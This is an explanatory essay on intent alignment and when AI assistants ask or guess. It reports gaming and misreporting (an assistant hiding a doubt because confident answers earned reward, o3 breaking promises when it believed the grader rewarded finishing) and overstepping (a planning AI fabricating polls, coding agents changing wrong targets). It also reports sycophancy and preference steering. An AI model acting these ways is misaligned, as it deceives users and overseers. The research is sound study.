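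Task ambiguity gives another reason to prefer the first reading. Two people could write Ruth's sentence, one meaning clients and the other meaning deadlines. An assistant that sorts by client for both is aligned *de re* with the first person and misaligned with the second, even though its behavior is the same.

Christiano also applied the definition to clarifying questions. An aligned assistant decides whether to ask about apples or oranges based on its best guesses about how important the choice is to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. These are the quantities in the rule for when asking is worthwhile, but the assistant has to estimate all of them. It can misjudge them, for instance by not understanding when it may interrupt H, so failing to ask when it should have can be an honest mistake, just like the wrong guess that follows.

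Rohin Shah later described intent alignment as something like a generalization of assistance games. An assistant that is trying to help would presumably keep track of what the person might want and look for evidence about it, even if its programmer didn't assume that the person has a fixed reward and knows it. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the assistant does this well.

### When silence is harder to excuse

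Three hypothetical assistants each sort Ruth's mail by client without asking, and all three guess wrong. The first never considered sorting by deadline. The second thought there was a 5% chance that Ruth wanted that, and judged that she would rather not be disturbed. The third put the chance at 30% and expected that she would want to be asked, but it acts to score well, and in training it had scored better for prompt, confident replies. By Christiano's definition, the first two are aligned and the third is not, even though all three sort the mail the same way.

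This suggests that a model can be intent-aligned when it guesses wrong without asking, but has a bad motive if it hides a doubt because answers earn reward. The inference is plausible, but it depends on what counts as a doubt in a model and on whether we can tell why the model didn't express it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls it misalignment when an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the AI didn't know. The paper deliberately defines "knowing" broadly, to include any factor the system could in principle predict, even one it can't put into words, so long as researchers could train a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) to detect it. Its example of a mistake is an AI telling a joke about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

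Ruth's unstated rule is like the funeral, because nothing inside the assistant could reveal it. But a 30% doubt that a probe can read counts as known, even if the assistant never thought about hiding it. The second assistant also had a readable doubt. It isn't misaligned, because Shah and colleagues also require that the system's designers would not endorse the reason for the harmful output, and sensible designers would accept silence about a 5% doubt over a folder. So whether hiding a doubt shows misalignment depends on the reason for hiding it.

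Their test is stricter than Christiano's in one respect. Suppose the first assistant overlooked deadlines only because the people who rated its training examples all happened to sort by sender. Christiano could call that an honest error. Shah and colleagues could call it misalignment, because their test includes biases that training has made instinctive. But their test is also looser, because it refers to the developer's intent, not the user's. If a company trained its assistant to avoid questions because questions drive customers away, the third assistant would be doing what its developer wanted, and only Ruth would have reason to complain.

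It is difficult to tell from a model's behaviour why it doesn't ask, because training that rewards confident answers could lead to the same behaviour in two ways. It could teach the model that users dislike questions, which is a false belief about people like Ruth, or it could teach the model to aim for a high training score.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate such cases. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other implied the reverse. They gave both copies the same job and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader. They used training to instil these beliefs because a capable model might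 recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test, and respond to that.

In one job, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. A late version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version from the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training.

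Both versions came from a training run without safety training, and the strength of the trend varied from task to task, so these figures can't be read as rates for released assistants. The tests also concerned coding and honesty rather than clarifying questions, but the method could carry over. Researchers could teach one copy of the model that graders reward immediate answers and users like to be asked, teach another copy the opposite, and count the questions each one asks. If the copies did what they believed users wanted, the model's silence would have come from a false belief about users, which better information would correct. If they did what they believed graders rewarded, telling the model more about Ruth wouldn't help, and developers would have to change what they reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that even this may only teach the model what is rewarded in that setting.

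### The dispute over what the definition leaves out

In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Rohin Shah recast it as a way to divide the problem of building AI that does what people want. Researchers had often split that problem into defining the right behaviour and then getting a machine to optimise for it. Shah proposed splitting it into motivation and competence, by first building a system that is trying to do what people want and then making it capable enough to succeed.

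Shah's main argument for separating motive from competence was that a well-meaning assistant that lacks skill will probably cause small problems, whereas a powerful system that optimises for a slightly wrong definition can produce very bad results. He could also imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals. The new split also leaves room for the AI and the person to talk as they go, which the older split between definition and optimisation makes awkward. Shah granted that the new split was imprecise and that researchers had done little work on it.

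Wei Dai, another participant, thought this a good explanation but objected that "competence" now included two problems Dai considered urgent: helping people understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Putting them outside "alignment" implied that they mattered less. Dai pointed out that even an AI trying to help could damage people's values. It might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, or produce wrong but extremely persuasive arguments at their own request.

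Christiano conceded that a definition is a bad way to set priorities and said he shouldn't have called the excluded problems less urgent. He still wanted to treat them separately, and he guessed that work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. Shah replied that a well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help people understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. He was less hopeful about manipulation, because defending against it takes great skill and can't be postponed, but he thought the problem was further away.

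Dai answered that an AI with little idea of what people value can't tell which actions are high-impact. Christiano's assistant faces the same difficulty in deciding whether to ask a single clarifying question, because it can't estimate how important the decision is to H without already knowing something about what H cares about. If the assistant doesn't know that a missed reminder from the tax office would mean a heavy fine for Ruth, it may sincerely conclude that her two folders aren't worth asking about. Dai was right here that good motives leave a large part of the problem unsolved. The distinction between motive and competence is still useful, because a developer who wants to fix the assistant needs to know which one failed.

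Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether anyone could draw the line between being wrong about what a user wants and pursuing something unrelated. A system that infers people's wishes by watching them, but has poor assumptions about how people behave, might arrive at an entirely wrong goal. Shah thought such a system was not intent-aligned, though he admitted the case was fuzzy. He was more confident that it was not corrigible, meaning roughly that it would not let people correct it.

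Correcting the assistant is a useful test. If Ruth says "no, I meant deadlines", an assistant that was trying to do what she wanted will change its rule, while one that had come to care about sorting by client has no reason to. But an assistant that seeks reward would also change its rule if it expected a good score for obeying. Accepting correction is therefore evidence against a fixed wrong goal, but much weaker evidence about motive in general.

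### What a question is meant to recover

Christiano said that "what H wants" was an even more problematic phrase than "trying". Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that an AI could be aligned with. Each would lead to a different question for Ruth, or to none:

| Target | What the assistant would do | What it might ask Ruth | Gabriel's main objection |
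|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | "Which folder is for important messages?" | Obeying literally can miss the point, as King Midas found |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | "Is it the client or the deadline that makes a message important?" | Intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Nothing; it looks at which messages she opens first | Many different goals fit the same behaviour, and people make bad choices |
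| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | "Sorting by client puts the tax office's reminders in the other folder. Is that all right?" | An informed person can still want to harm herself or others |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | "Would you work better if I held your mail until noon?" | What is good for her may wrong somebody else |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines that | "This message contains a colleague's medical details. Should other people see it?" | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

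Gabriel favours principles that combine these, such as leaving people free to direct the AI within limits that protect others. The natural target for most clarifying questions is the intention, with some information added. In the exchange with Dai, Christiano said he meant "want" in a mildly idealised sense, so a helper would have made a mistake by failing to mention something that would completely change his mind about what he wanted. By that standard, telling Ruth about the tax reminders is part of trying to do what she wants.

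Going further is riskier because the assistant's opinion starts to replace Ruth's. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that helps to plan a city and gives every neighbourhood the same layout. It knows that most people would dislike the plan but believes that they would agree "if they knew better", so it fabricates polls and hides complaints. An assistant avoids this if it asks Ruth about the tax reminders and accepts her answer, but not if it keeps asking until she gives the answer it considers informed.

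Accepting her answer has a drawback too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". Gabriel explains adaptive preferences by citing the economist Amartya Sen's remark that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little. If Ruth gave up on quiet mornings years ago, she may ask for an alert about every client message without mentioning that she would love to have none before ten. Her answer would be honest and the assistant would carry it out correctly, but she still wouldn't get the quiet mornings she would love.

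The assistant could instead ask Ruth the reasons for her choices. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options, and defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. An assistant can ask users about past choices in which they applied those criteria. If it asked Ruth, "What made you answer that one first?", it might learn that she hates to keep people waiting, which would also help it handle messages that no rule about clients or deadlines covers. But the question takes more thought to answer, and the assistant has to interpret her reply, which it could also get wrong.

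Rogero (2025) argues in *Intent alignment seems incoherent* that this is a general problem with asking. Every answer is in ordinary language and brings new ambiguities, which the AI must either resolve itself or ask about, so at some point it has to decide to stop asking. Rogero also argues that people have no single coherent intent to discover, only conflicting urges. An AI that handled all of this well would in effect be working out what people would want on full reflection, but it would end up misaligned if it handled this badly.

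Seth Herd, who wrote *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, agreed that people have few long-term intentions. But Herd uses "intent alignment" to mean alignment with a person's short-term wishes, which is close to following instructions as the person meant them, and considers that coherent. Rogero doubted that limiting the term to short-term wishes removes the difficulty.

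After Ruth answers one or two questions about her mailbox, the remaining ambiguity rarely changes where a message goes, so the assistant can stop asking long before it has a full account of her values. Rogero, however, was writing about AI that does alignment research on its developers' behalf. The instructions there are broader, and an assistant that stopped asking too early could do much more damage.

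### Preferences that form when the question is put

If Ruth is still undecided about former clients, she need not be irrational. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to plans that are typically partial, and that people fill in the details as needed. Gabriel adds that an AI that works fast may reach choices for which a person's stated intentions give incomplete guidance.

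If she decides only because the assistant asked, her answer may depend on the wording of the question. Suppose that 70% of people in her position say yes to "Should former clients count as important?", while 60% say yes to "Should I keep former clients out of the important folder?" Former clients would go in the important folder for 70% of people under the first wording but only 40% under the second, so at least 30% would get a different result if the wording changed. An assistant that updates by Bayes' rule won't detect this if its model of the user assumes a settled preference.

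Asking may still be right, because it leaves the decision to Ruth, and she may care about that even if she would have accepted either outcome. If she doesn't care, the assistant might as well pick a reasonable rule and mention it.

An assistant can also steer a user by how it words a question. "Shall I sort by client, as most people do?" is likely to get a quick yes, and sorting by client is easy. If developers reward the assistant for satisfied users, it benefits from leading Ruth to a preference it can easily satisfy. It would gain nothing from this in a standard assistance game, where what she wants is fixed before play begins. Christiano described a much larger version of this problem to Filan as a risk separate from misalignment. AI could change how people talk and think about what they want, and a society that took a bad path would be "by construction now happy with where you are",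 with nobody outside to notice the error.

The user can also influence the model, with the same result. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which a user said whether they liked an argument before asking a model to assess it. The model's assessment matched the user's view 80% of the time. If Ruth mentions a half-formed hunch about former clients and the assistant tells her it makes good sense, she may end up with a firm preference that neither of them has examined.

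The distinction between motive and competence applies to steering a user's answer as it does to staying silent. An assistant that accidentally sways Ruth's answer by wording a question badly is still trying to do what she wants, unlike one that chooses the wording to get a convenient answer. Ruth would have trouble telling which had happened, especially since she would be content with the result. Li and colleagues did check for shifted preferences when they tried GATE on people.

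Some precautions work whatever the motive. The assistant can show Ruth two real messages from former clients and ask where each belongs, without recommending a folder. It can record her reply as provisional and ask again if she starts filing messages differently. It can also offer "I haven't decided" as an answer. If she chooses that, the assistant can leave former clients' messages in her inbox until she has dealt with a few of them herself.

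## Experiments on guessing: how well models infer what was not said

If the assistant guesses correctly, Ruth doesn't have to read a question or risk being influenced by its wording. People also like helpers who don't need everything spelled out, but the case for guessing depends on how often models guess correctly. In 2022 experiments, some models matched or beat people at working out a rule from examples. In tests of whether models meet requirements that nobody stated, they do well on matters of common practice and much worse on the rest.

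### Working out a rule from examples

Tamkin and colleagues made AmbiBench as simple as they could. Every sentence has two features, either of which could decide its label. In some sentences the subject is a human or an animal, and the place is indoors or outdoors. Others have a male or female pronoun and mention a religious or a secular leader. The rest have a proper or a common noun as their subject, and either contain a negation or don't. This makes six tasks in three pairs. A complete prompt built from the templates looks like this:

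```
Output 'X' if the sentence contains a [category withheld] and 'Y' otherwise.

The snake is in the jungle.
>X

The critic is in the courtroom.
>Y

The reporter is in the lagoon.
>
```

The words in brackets are part of the prompt. The answer is X if the withheld category is an outdoor location and Y if it is an animal. Both rules fit the two labelled sentences. In the informative version of the test, the instruction names the category, which removes the ambiguity.

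Each model received 720 prompts of each version. The researchers also recruited people online, using a different person for each prompt so that nobody could learn from earlier ones. Without being told the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, the level expected by chance. The exception was negation, which people got right every time. Apparently they all found a "not" so noticeable that they assumed it was the rule. Shared instincts of this kind can help people understand each other's vague requests, but the models didn't show this one.

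When the instruction named the category, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did poorly, including two very large ones without that training.

In a longer test, people and models labelled twenty sentences in a row without being told the category, and saw the correct answer after each one. Text-davinci-002 clearly beat the 96 human participants, although Tamkin and colleagues warn that some of them may have been tired or distracted. Every model did considerably worse than a Bayesian oracle, an ideal learner that guesses at random until the examples rule out the rival rule and then answers perfectly. An unrelated rival rule still fits after five examples only one time in sixteen, so the oracle should be right about 97% of the time on the sixth sentence.

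The researchers then trained an ordinary version of GPT-3 on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Training on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement. A model can therefore learn to handle ambiguity from very little data, provided the data are ambiguous.

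AmbiBench tests only inference, because the model has to answer X or Y. After two examples with the category withheld, the most useful reply to a real user would be "Do you mean the animal or the place?", but AmbiBench would mark it wrong. The scores therefore show how quickly a model narrows down the possible rules, but not whether it recognizes that more than one is still possible.

Users may also find it hard to check what a model has inferred. Tamkin and colleagues gave the two best models twenty examples, then asked them to name the hidden category. The models sometimes named it correctly for religious leaders and proper nouns, but struggled with the other four categories even though they labelled the sentences well.

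A smaller experiment shows how such a guess could go wrong at work. The researchers had text-davinci-002 write commands that create storage space on Amazon's cloud for named employees. Both examples in the prompt happened to use Japanese names and a data centre in Japan. For new employees, the model sometimes switched to another location, and it did so far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one more example with a name of the same origin almost entirely fixed this. But the location is a small part of a long command, so a user might not notice the problem.

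### Meeting requirements that nobody stated

Yang and colleagues studied underspecified requests for three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. For each task, they collected twenty requirements from developers' real prompts, brainstorming by a language model and an analysis of models' mistakes. They kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators considered it important. A script or a language model then checked every output against every requirement. A person reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts and agreed with 95.6%.

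Each prompt stated ten of the twenty requirements and omitted the rest. Yang and colleagues counted an omitted requirement as guessed if a model met it in at least 98% of its outputs. The overall figure of 41.1%, for GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini, uses this strict standard. The rate depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

| Unstated requirement | Share guessed |
|---|---|
| Concerns format, such as opening with a summary | 70.7% |
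| Comes from a developer's existing prompt | 65.2% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some conditions, such as a weather warning | 22.9% |

The 65.2% figure strongly supports guessing, because it means that developers wrote down many things the models would have done anyway. Yang and colleagues suggest that format requirements are common enough for models to learn them in training. Conditional requirements cover unusual cases, which are harder to anticipate.

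Some of the misses may not be failures. For example, one travel requirement calls for a section on the safety of travelling alone, which a family of four would probably not want. A single annotator's vote was enough to include a requirement, so the tests partly measure whether models share particular people's tastes. In a later revision, Yang and colleagues added health advice and lesson planning, where models guessed only 25.1% of the unstated requirements.

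A model can also stop guessing correctly after its developer updates it. The researchers compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Declines of more than 20% affected 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. After one update, for example, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. Someone who had relied on that behaviour without asking for it would have had no warning.

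Stating every requirement isn't a solution either, because models miss more of them when a prompt contains many. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. With nineteen in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some of the requirements conflicted, but performance also fell on many that had no obvious conflict. Yang and colleagues then had a program search for the best subset to state, which made prompts 41 to 45% shorter and raised accuracy by 3.8% on average. Leaving out requirements can therefore help, provided that the developer has tested which ones the model meets by default.

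That testing takes longer than one might expect. If each output has a chance p of showing a noticeable mistake, the chance of seeing none in n outputs is (1 − p)^n. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a requirement applies to a fifth of inputs and the model violates it in half of those, so p is 0.1. A developer would have to read 29 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem. If Ruth's assistant made mistakes at this rate, she would have a 12% chance of seeing nothing wrong in its first twenty messages.

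### Newer models and longer tasks

Newer models are very good at filling ordinary gaps in language. *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) tested whether models recognise that the same verb calls up different background knowledge in different contexts. Running a shop, for instance, involves stock and customers, while running a race doesn't. Several large models scored higher than the human reference.

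Agents do less well when they have to find out what a request involves and then act on it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested sixteen models on 205 requests on a simulated iPhone, where the models could not ask questions. In one request, a user wants to connect a colleague's earphones so that they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. The agent should also switch the sound to mono so that both hear everything, centre the balance, and restart the podcast if the change pauses it.

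The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of the scenarios. But the researchers had kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so this figure is a poor guide to how often agents fail at typical requests. When a model met only some of the criteria, it had often acted without first looking around.

More recent tests compare how well models do with and without the missing information. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to make it retry the payment. The records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so the agent can't learn it by asking her and has to read the records.

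Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks of this kind. Each has five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's files or by running experiments, but the first instruction covers at most two of them. The eight strongest models they tested each scored 53 to 67 points lower with this instruction than with the full specification.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, studied requirements that come from a client. They built 100 tasks from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, and had two models build the software with no client to talk to, then again with the complete requirements. In *AM-Bench*, five models attempted 48 tasks from which the researchers had removed the goal, the context or the constraints. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed in full:

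| Study and model | Missing information | With everything stated | When guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, MiMo-v2.6-Pro | Requirements the project reveals | 81.3% | 28.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Requirements the project reveals | 64.1% | 10.9% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | The client's requirements | 75% | 6% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash | The client's requirements | 71% | 5% |
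| *AM-Bench*, all models | The goal | 76.5% | 12.5% |
| *AM-Bench*, all models | The constraints | 76.5% | 0% |

These scores make guessing look worse than it is, because one missed requirement fails the whole task. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol met 48.8% of the individual requirements, although the first instruction covered only about one in seven. GPT-5.6 Luna earned about 41% on questions about what the client wanted without talking to the client. Its software had to pass tests that depended on details such as the exact form of inputs and outputs, and a real client might have accepted some of the programs that failed. The strict score is right for tasks where one missed requirement makes the result unusable, such as a payment system that meets four requirements out of five but charges customers twice.

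The last row of the table covers runs in which the constraints were missing. Agents finished the work in 77.5% of these runs, slightly more often than with full information, but broke a hidden restriction every time. It is hard to blame the agents for breaking rules that nobody mentioned, but the result is still a risk for users, who would see finished work and no sign that anything was wrong.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured such mistakes in 69 software operations jobs, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. The researchers wrote each request in 32 ways. Some versions named the exact target, and others used a phrase like "the old one". When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Vague targets were the main reason for changing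 the wrong thing. The agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would be widespread and hard to reverse. The researchers had turned off the confirmation prompts, so these rates are for agents acting without that check.

### Would better models make questions unnecessary?

There is a good case that clarifying questions are a temporary fix for models that don't yet understand people well enough. Tamkin and colleagues greatly improved an old model's guesses with 272 examples. In 72 of 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent had mishandled the evidence about what the task required. In 21 of them, it had run a check that printed the problem but never fixed it. Future models should get better at this. Guessing also has a clear advantage when users don't know the answer. If the agent had asked the shop owner whether timed-out payments had gone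 through, she would have had to look it up, which the agent could do faster.

But progress so far has been uneven. On the iPhone scenarios, GPT-5 scored 44.9%, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 20.5% and 33.7%. In *AM-Bench*, the two GPT-5.6 models ranked first and second with full information, and fourth and last when information was unclear or missing. The lower rankings may be partly unfair, since agents that stopped to ask got no reply. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) found that six standard benchmarks poorly predicted how well models offer useful next steps once a task is done. Developers probably have to train models for this kind of inference rather than wait for it to come with general ability.

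*TestJack* (2026), a method for checking coding benchmarks, treats an unstated requirement as inferable if most of the models it examines meet the requirement without being told. According to the paper, though, an agent may recognise a requirement and still skip it, because training that scores code by running tests gives no credit for behaviour the tests don't cover. A model can therefore score low on unstated requirements either because it failed to understand them or because training didn't reward it for meeting them.

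How much models can improve at guessing depends on where the missing information is. A model can learn common practice, such as keeping every message when sorting someone's mail, and better models will infer more about Ruth from her sent mail.

If a client told Ruth by phone that he was taking his business elsewhere and she hasn't written it down, no assistant, however capable, can infer this private fact from her request or her mailbox. Gaps that neither the request nor the available records can fill seem to be common. In 100 real coding sessions that Liu and colleagues analysed, 56% of first instructions left out something that the work turned out to need. The project itself would not have revealed 48% of the useful requirements that users added later.

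The Upwork jobs show the same limit. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 6% to 75% when only the information it had changed. When it could question a simulated client before starting, it reached 49%. Only two models worked without a client, so the experiment can't show how much better the strongest models would guess. They might make more reasonable assumptions, but they would still have to make them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that a model can answer confidently by silently filling in facts it never asked about, and the user may not know that the model lacked them.

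Individual taste is a limit too. Even the best guess about Ruth's folders would fail everyone who meant the other rule, and such failures add up when a request leaves several details open. Suppose there are five, and for each one 80% of users prefer the same option. If the preferences are independent, a perfect guesser gets every detail right for only

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

of users. That may not matter much if the details are minor and easy to change. Users who care about all five, however, will find something wrong two times out of three.

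An assistant that remembers a user's earlier choices can guess better than one that has to treat her as a typical user. After a few weeks of corrections, Ruth's assistant might know that she sorts by client, wants short summaries and never reads newsletters. Remembering this would probably remove the need for more questions than using a more capable model with no record of her. But her past choices can mislead the assistant if her work or preferences change, and they don't cover situations she has never faced. If a journalist writes to her for the first time, the assistant still has to ask her what to do or make a guess she might have to correct.

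## Experiments on asking: whether models ask when they need to

Ruth's assistant can ask her what a client told her by phone, but first it has to notice that something is missing, decide that asking is worthwhile, and choose a question that brings out the missing fact. Early benchmarks focused on the first step. AmbiEnt (2023) tested whether models could recognise the different readings of an ambiguous sentence, and CLAMBER (2024) did something similar for users' questions. The models of the time did poorly on both. Newer experiments also test what models do after they notice a gap.

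### Noticing ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google. Of these, 425 were clear and 575 were ambiguous, like "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film.

The study had three settings. In the first, the models responded to the questions. In the second, they read a definition of ambiguity and judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the third, another model marked whether each reply from the first setting contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Su and Cardie repeated the tests with relevant Wikipedia passages added to each question.

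| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked when given passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
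| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0% |

Nine of the ten models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity without showing it.

The models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than they first appear, because they also labeled many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B labeled 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so its labels were almost useless for telling them apart. Even for the best models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap between these two rates was only about 24 percentage points. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it labeled a question ambiguous, it would have unnecessarily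 asked three in five of the users whose questions were clear, so these models needed better judgement as well as more willingness to ask.

The first setting may also understate how often models ask, because its instructions told them to answer directly. A reply naming the actress in each of the three films would have counted as a plain answer too, even though it covers every reading. All ten models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants.

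The Wikipedia passages raised accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but made clarifying questions even rarer in eight of the ten models. Su and Cardie describe this as a wider gap between recognition and behaviour. The gap did widen in four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which recognised more of the ambiguous questions with the passages and almost stopped asking. In the other six, recognition fell as well, from 80% to 62% for GPT-4o, for example.

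In both groups, supporting text seems to make a question look answerable. A passage can list everyone who has played Annie without showing which film the user has in mind. An assistant that searches Ruth's old mail could find plenty to act on and fail to ask her a question that only she can answer.

### Finding the facts that change the decision

A model that is willing to ask still has to choose a useful question. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and some records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows several facts about the day that are missing from the records or wrong in them. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles, and only the operator knows that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40.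 The agent can ask questions and run calculations before it submits a plan, and it is told in its instructions that only the first plan counts.

An optimisation solver, a program that finds the best plan under given constraints, works out how much each fact matters. Let ℓ₀(x) be the loss from plan x if the fact doesn't hold, and ℓ₁(x) the loss if it does. Losses run from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that is infeasible, meaning that nobody could carry it out. The value of the fact is then:

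Δ = min over x of max{ℓ₀(x), ℓ₁(x)}

Δ is the loss an agent risks, even with its safest plan, if it doesn't ask. Like the value of information, Δ is zero when the same plan is best either way. It is based on the worse case rather than an average, so nobody has to estimate how likely the fact is.

A task about blending sweets shows why this differs from counting how much an agent has learned. The records have the wrong prices for two ingredients, glucose syrup and maltose. Correcting either price lowers the best possible profit. But once the agent knows the other facts, only the maltose correction changes the best recipe, so asking about the syrup would teach the agent something without changing what it should make.

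Tang and colleagues also gave the operator decoys, which resemble the decisive facts but don't change the best plan. In the task with two vehicles, the decoy is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. An agent that asks about everything will learn decisive facts and decoys equally often, but one that works out what its plan depends on should learn decisive facts more often than decoys.

| Model | Questions per task | Infeasible first plans | Decisive facts learned | Decoys learned |
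|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the agents had every fact from the start, only 5 to 28% of their plans were infeasible, so most of the failures came from missing information. The three models that asked regularly learned 39 to 52% of the decisive facts and 32 to 41% of the decoys. This small gap disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the decoys. Tasks have about three decisive facts on average, and missing one can make the plan infeasible, so learning half of them often isn't enough.

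Ask2Decide is harder than most conversations because the operator answers only questions about specific objects, so "Is anything different today?" gets no useful reply. This rule stops agents from collecting every fact with one question, but a real dispatcher would probably mention a truck that broke down that morning. The low scores therefore show that agents are bad at working out which details to check, and they may do better with people who volunteer information.

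The agents could also revise a rejected plan twice, which reduced their average loss from between 0.60 and 0.98 to between 0.42 and 0.62. GLM-5.3 Flash improved a great deal despite asking almost nothing. On the easy and medium tasks, the other three models finished with losses of 0.13 or less. This is good evidence for acting first and accepting correction on small problems, if someone spots the mistake in time. The operators in these tests could see how each plan compared with the true facts, but a real dispatcher might not discover the mistake until vehicle 1 came back late.

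### Simulated users and real ones

Experiments on asking need someone to answer the model's questions. Researchers usually use a user simulator, a language model with a hidden goal and instructions to reply as a user would. To see how realistic these simulators are, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, which covered 22 of the tasks and produced 321 replies. The participants weren't experts in logistics or staffing, so they had notes with the hidden facts, the check on each plan and optional hints. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the planning agent in every session.

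After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact that would fix it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulator's replies. The people's replies were also short, with a median of 15 characters. A person might write "no, too late", while the simulator would explain that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00. The replies probably differ because a language model with the facts in its instructions tends to give full and polite answers, whereas people type as little as they can. The simulator's full corrections let an agent fix its plan without asking anything, which makes the agent look better at recovering from mistakes than it is.

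The ordinary simulator made DeepSeek look worse at the start and slightly better at the end than it did with people. Its first plan was infeasible in 48.5% of runs with the simulator and 32.9% of sessions with people. After revisions, the figures were 6.1% and 7.6%. Tang and colleagues therefore built a second simulator that imitates how the participants behaved, including how often they withheld the correction, and used it to compare the four models. Most other studies of asking still use simulators that nobody has checked against people in this way.

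### Coding agents with incomplete requests

The Upwork experiment by Li and colleagues shows how well agents can do when they are told to ask questions. Nine models questioned a simulated client for as long as they wanted and then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing all the tests on 67% of the tasks, and GLM-5.3 Flash did worst, with 39%. For the two models that also worked without a client, asking questions closed 62% and 52% of the gap between working from the incomplete request and working from the full requirements.

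Some of the remaining gap comes from misunderstanding the answers. When the client had fully disclosed a requirement, the models still described it wrongly in 2.8 to 6.4% of cases. Asking before starting still suits this kind of work. In the first quarter of the real conversations behind the tasks, clients revealed an average of 69% of the requirements missing from their first request.

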